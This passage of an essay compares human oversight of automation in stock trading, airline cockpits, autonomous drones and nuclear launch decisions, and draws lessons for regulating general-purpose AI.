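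Large exchanges have not adopted it, and Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) offer an explanation in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*. US exchanges earn very little from trading itself, about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side. They earn much more by selling fast data and space next to their computers, which brought in $675 million to $790 million in 2015. In their model, the first exchange to hold auctions would attract the trading and could charge for it. Rivals would then copy it, competition would push fees back to zero, and every exchange would have lost its income from selling speed.

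Suppose an exchange earns 100 million dollars a year from speed and would earn 1.5 billion a year as the only exchange running auctions. At an interest rate of 5 percent, 100 million a year forever is worth 2 billion today, so the exchange gains from switching only if its rivals need more than about 17 months to copy it. In the layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a firm that holds back alone is worse off from the start, whereas the first exchange to slow down would profit until rivals copied it. Fear of imitation stops it from switching. Budish and colleagues suggest that regulators could remove this obstacle by protecting the first exchange from imitation for a year or two, without forcing anyone to switch.

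Investors could also start their own exchange, but each loses too little to bother. The races cost about 0.005 percent of a trade, or 50 cents on 10,000 dollars, although the total is about 5 billion dollars a year.

Smaller exchanges have tried to slow trading. In 2017 the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a delay that would have dealt with the problem fully, but larger exchanges opposed it. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the plan in 2018. The Investors Exchange (IEX) sends incoming orders through a coil of cable that delays them by 350 microseconds, which gives its software time to update out-of-date prices. According to Markets Media's *IEX Moves Toward Q1 2026 Launch for Options Exchange*, IEX's share of US stock trading has grown to just over 2.5 percent since 2016.

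That share is small for a design that should win customers. Budish and colleagues say that IEX solves only part of the problem, but traders may also be less willing to change exchanges than the model assumes.

IEX has since won permission to use the delay for options. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, called the delay unfairly discriminatory. A federal appeals court rejected all of Citadel's objections in May, in an opinion reprinted in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel’s Petition Against IEX Options* (2026). IEX expected to open the options market in October 2026, according to a filing with the SEC, the US securities regulator.

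People still choose trading strategies, set limits on risk, and can switch a program off, but they may do so too late. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes. The staff were on the loop, but the losses grew faster than they could work out the cause.

US regulators require stock trading to pause when something may have gone badly wrong, which gives people time to respond. If the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent in a day, every US stock exchange normally has to stop trading for 15 minutes. Because the rule binds all of them, no exchange loses business to another by stopping. The rule leaves normal trading to computers.

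### Two pilots in the cockpit

Airlines could save money by flying with fewer pilots, and they have cut cockpit crews before. Until the 1980s, many large airliners carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981, a US presidential task force concluded that two people could fly the new jets safely, and airlines gradually dropped the flight engineer. The EU still requires two pilots on airline flights if the aircraft is a jet or has more than nine passenger seats.

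Aircraft manufacturers have asked the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined whether this would be as safe as having both pilots in the cockpit. The study, which EASA commissioned, drew on earlier research, interviews, a large survey and experiments in two flight simulators. Its authors concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", for several reasons:

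- **Illness.** In a simulation, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a pilot could no longer fly. Sensors are less reliable, especially when a pilot is only partly impaired.
- **Sleepiness.** A pilot's thinking can suffer for up to 35 minutes after waking. The experiments kept her out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most crews in one of them found it hard to obey this rule when something went wrong.
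- **Mistakes.** One pilot flying alone made an error in choosing an airport for a diversion. The crew corrected it only after the second pilot came back and they went through the decision together.
- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average, and the test shift lasted two and a half.

These findings don't prove that the plan is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, and one of the experiments had few participants. In that experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest, though the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

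The uncertainty favors the existing rule, because those who want to remove a pilot must show that it is safe. Green wants governments to meet a similar burden of proof before they use an algorithm. Aviation regulators can enforce that burden because airlines need their approval before flying with a new crew arrangement.

The financial pressure may also be weaker than it looks. The aim is to use fewer pilots on long flights, which now often carry a third or fourth so that the others can rest. But Rutten and colleagues, who assumed that the limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, expected no economic benefit. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment and training. Manufacturers therefore need changes to both the cockpit rules and the working-hour limits before the savings become large.

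The European aviation regulator, EASA, needs more research and new technology before it can recommend single-pilot flights, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). Airbus was expected to continue its own development, according to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025). Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on long flights with one pilot at the controls during the cruise, and that Lufthansa had taken part in the project but had no plans to use the system.

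The pilots' unions oppose any reduction in the number of pilots. In a paper for the UN's aviation body, the international pilots' federation IFALPA argued that automation can make two pilots safer but can't make up for a missing one. Pilots also have jobs to protect, so the study is stronger evidence than their statements. They don't claim to have won for good, and a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* says that the study is "not a final verdict".

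The two-pilot rule requires airlines to keep two pilots in the cockpit but doesn't limit how much the autopilot may do, and the autopilot already flies most of the cruise. The rule is easy to enforce because an inspector can count pilots and the whole crew would know if one were missing. It also keeps two people on board who can question each other as well as the automation.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

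No regulator governs both sides in a war. Each army decides how much its weapons may do without human control, and an enemy that doesn't observe the same limit may gain an immediate advantage.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human in the loop, because a commander might satisfy it by choosing the area, time and type of target and letting the weapon find the target itself. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Anthropic wanted a stricter limit than the directive's for its own model.

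Ukraine shows why an army may want more autonomy. An operator usually steers a small attack drone by video over a radio link. Enemy jamming often breaks that link near the target, where the operator needs it most. Both sides therefore use some drones that can follow a target by camera after the operator has marked it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that self-guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs 20 drones for three hits without self-guidance and four with it.

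The operator of such a drone is in the loop until she marks the target. If the link then fails, nobody is on the loop either, so she can't call off the attack if the soldiers in the vehicle surrender or an ambulance pulls up beside it. But she has still chosen the target, which separates this drone from one that searches for targets by itself.

Jamming has also led both armies to fly drones that an operator controls through a thin optical fiber, which trails behind the drone, often for ten kilometers or more. Jammers can't block the fiber, so the operator sees the target and steers until impact. The fiber adds weight and can snag or break, so self-guidance remains attractive. Still, the use of fiber shows that even in a war for survival, an army may accept these drawbacks to keep a person in control if the person makes the weapon work better.

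### The talks on a binding rule

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. In 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

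The latest UN conference on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026. It made further progress but did not open treaty talks. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). A group of experts now has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

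Ukraine was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a protocol on autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A country can want a limit that also binds its enemy and still use every drone it has until that limit is in place. Many parents in the experiments on AI for teenagers took the same position.

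Supporters of a binding rule point out that a person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know whom, when or where it will strike. The law of war requires her to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm, which is hard if she can't predict the attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also reports the UN human rights office's warning that armed groups and criminals could obtain such weapons. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A drone that follows a tank chosen by its operator could probably stay legal under that approach.

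Opponents can reply that the law of war already applies to these weapons, and that a drone with a steady camera may hit fewer bystanders than an operator with a failing video link. I find their practical argument harder to answer. The same drone can run software that waits for an operator or software that doesn't, and an inspector can't tell which one it used last week.

 A state that kept its promise could not be sure that its enemy had done the same.

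Supporters could leave the consensus process and write their own treaty, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but it led many other countries to give up landmines. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. Such a treaty can last for decades and still lose the members who feel most threatened by a country outside it.

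### The decision to use nuclear weapons

The biggest military powers have been more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. It also doesn't mention the AI that might interpret radar and satellite data before a president decides. As with the bank's risk score, a person can make the final decision but base it mostly on a machine's output.

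Both countries have a selfish reason to keep the promise. Automating the decision would save minutes, but a mistake could destroy the country that made it. Such a mistake is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's disaster, which ruins both rivals, than to a drone attack, which benefits one side. The reason is weaker for a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if that happened, though by most accounts a duty crew still had to act.

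A person can also add knowledge that the warning system lacks. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. One case can't show how often officers would judge correctly, but it shows that an officer needs a reason for doubt that doesn't come from the machine.

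### The four fields compared

The table splits weapons into two rows because drones and nuclear weapons give states such different incentives.

| Field | Who sets the rule | Can others see a breach? | Gain from leaving the person out | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at the board | FIDE | Usually, but not a single hint | Far stronger play | The contest that people watch |
| Securities trading | Regulators and exchanges | Yes, from order records | The trade itself, when speed decides | Strategy, risk limits and a response to crises |
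| Airline cockpits | Aviation regulators | Yes, by counting pilots | Little under current limits on working hours | Cross-checks and help if a pilot falls ill |
| Weapons: drones | Each army | Rarely | Several times as many hits under jamming | The choice of target and the power to call off an attack |
| Weapons: nuclear launch | Each nuclear state | Hardly | A few minutes | Doubts about a false alarm |

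Trading has no rule that a person must approve each order, so its row describes the conditions such a rule would face. Regulators could easily enforce one, since exchanges record every order, but they have not tried, probably because a person adds so little to a trade that lasts a fraction of a second.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI is easy to copy, and people can use it in private, so the chess comparison is useful mainly where people work under supervision. A university can hold an exam in a hall without phones, much as FIDE does for tournaments. An essay written at home is closer to correspondence chess, and a ban on AI there would mostly restrain honest students. It also matters whether the audience cares who does the work. Concertgoers may insist on a human pianist, but few borrowers care whether a person wrote their loan agreement.

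Trading is a good guide to markets where the fastest offer wins, such as automated auctions for online advertising. It is a much weaker guide to mortgages, where a bank loses little by taking half an hour to review an application. The emergency stop could be useful in both. For example, a regulator could require every bank to pause automatic decisions if its refusal rate doubled within a day, and to have people examine a sample before lending resumed. The regulator could check the bank's records to see whether it had paused.

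The cockpit comparison is imperfect because AI is harder to regulate than aircraft. A few manufacturers build large airliners, and each model needs approval before it carries passengers. The same AI model can write a poem or recommend a dismissal, so no regulator could test every use in advance. Companies can also download some models and run them on their own computers, beyond the developer's control. But a regulator can still control a bank's lending or a hospital's diagnoses by licensing the place where the decision takes effect, without controlling every copy of the software.

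Such a regulator could set a staffing minimum that an inspector can check by counting, as the two-pilot rule does. If a loan officer may decide no more than 40 applications in an eight-hour day, she has 12 minutes for each, compared with less than two and a half when she handles 200. The Swedish breast screening trial used a similar minimum of one radiologist per scan. Meeting a minimum doesn't prove that anyone is paying attention, and an officer could still ask a chatbot on her phone. But the limit stops the bank from giving her more files than she can read, and it costs every bank under the rule about the same.

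The weapons talks are a better guide to agreements between countries on AI than to domestic rules, which a government can enforce by inspecting companies and punishing them. An international agreement would require the countries with the most advanced AI to accept limits, and others could not easily check that they were complying, because software is even easier to hide than a drone. Nuclear weapons are some reason to hope that rivals will restrain themselves without much trust, but only for uses of AI that both believe could destroy them.
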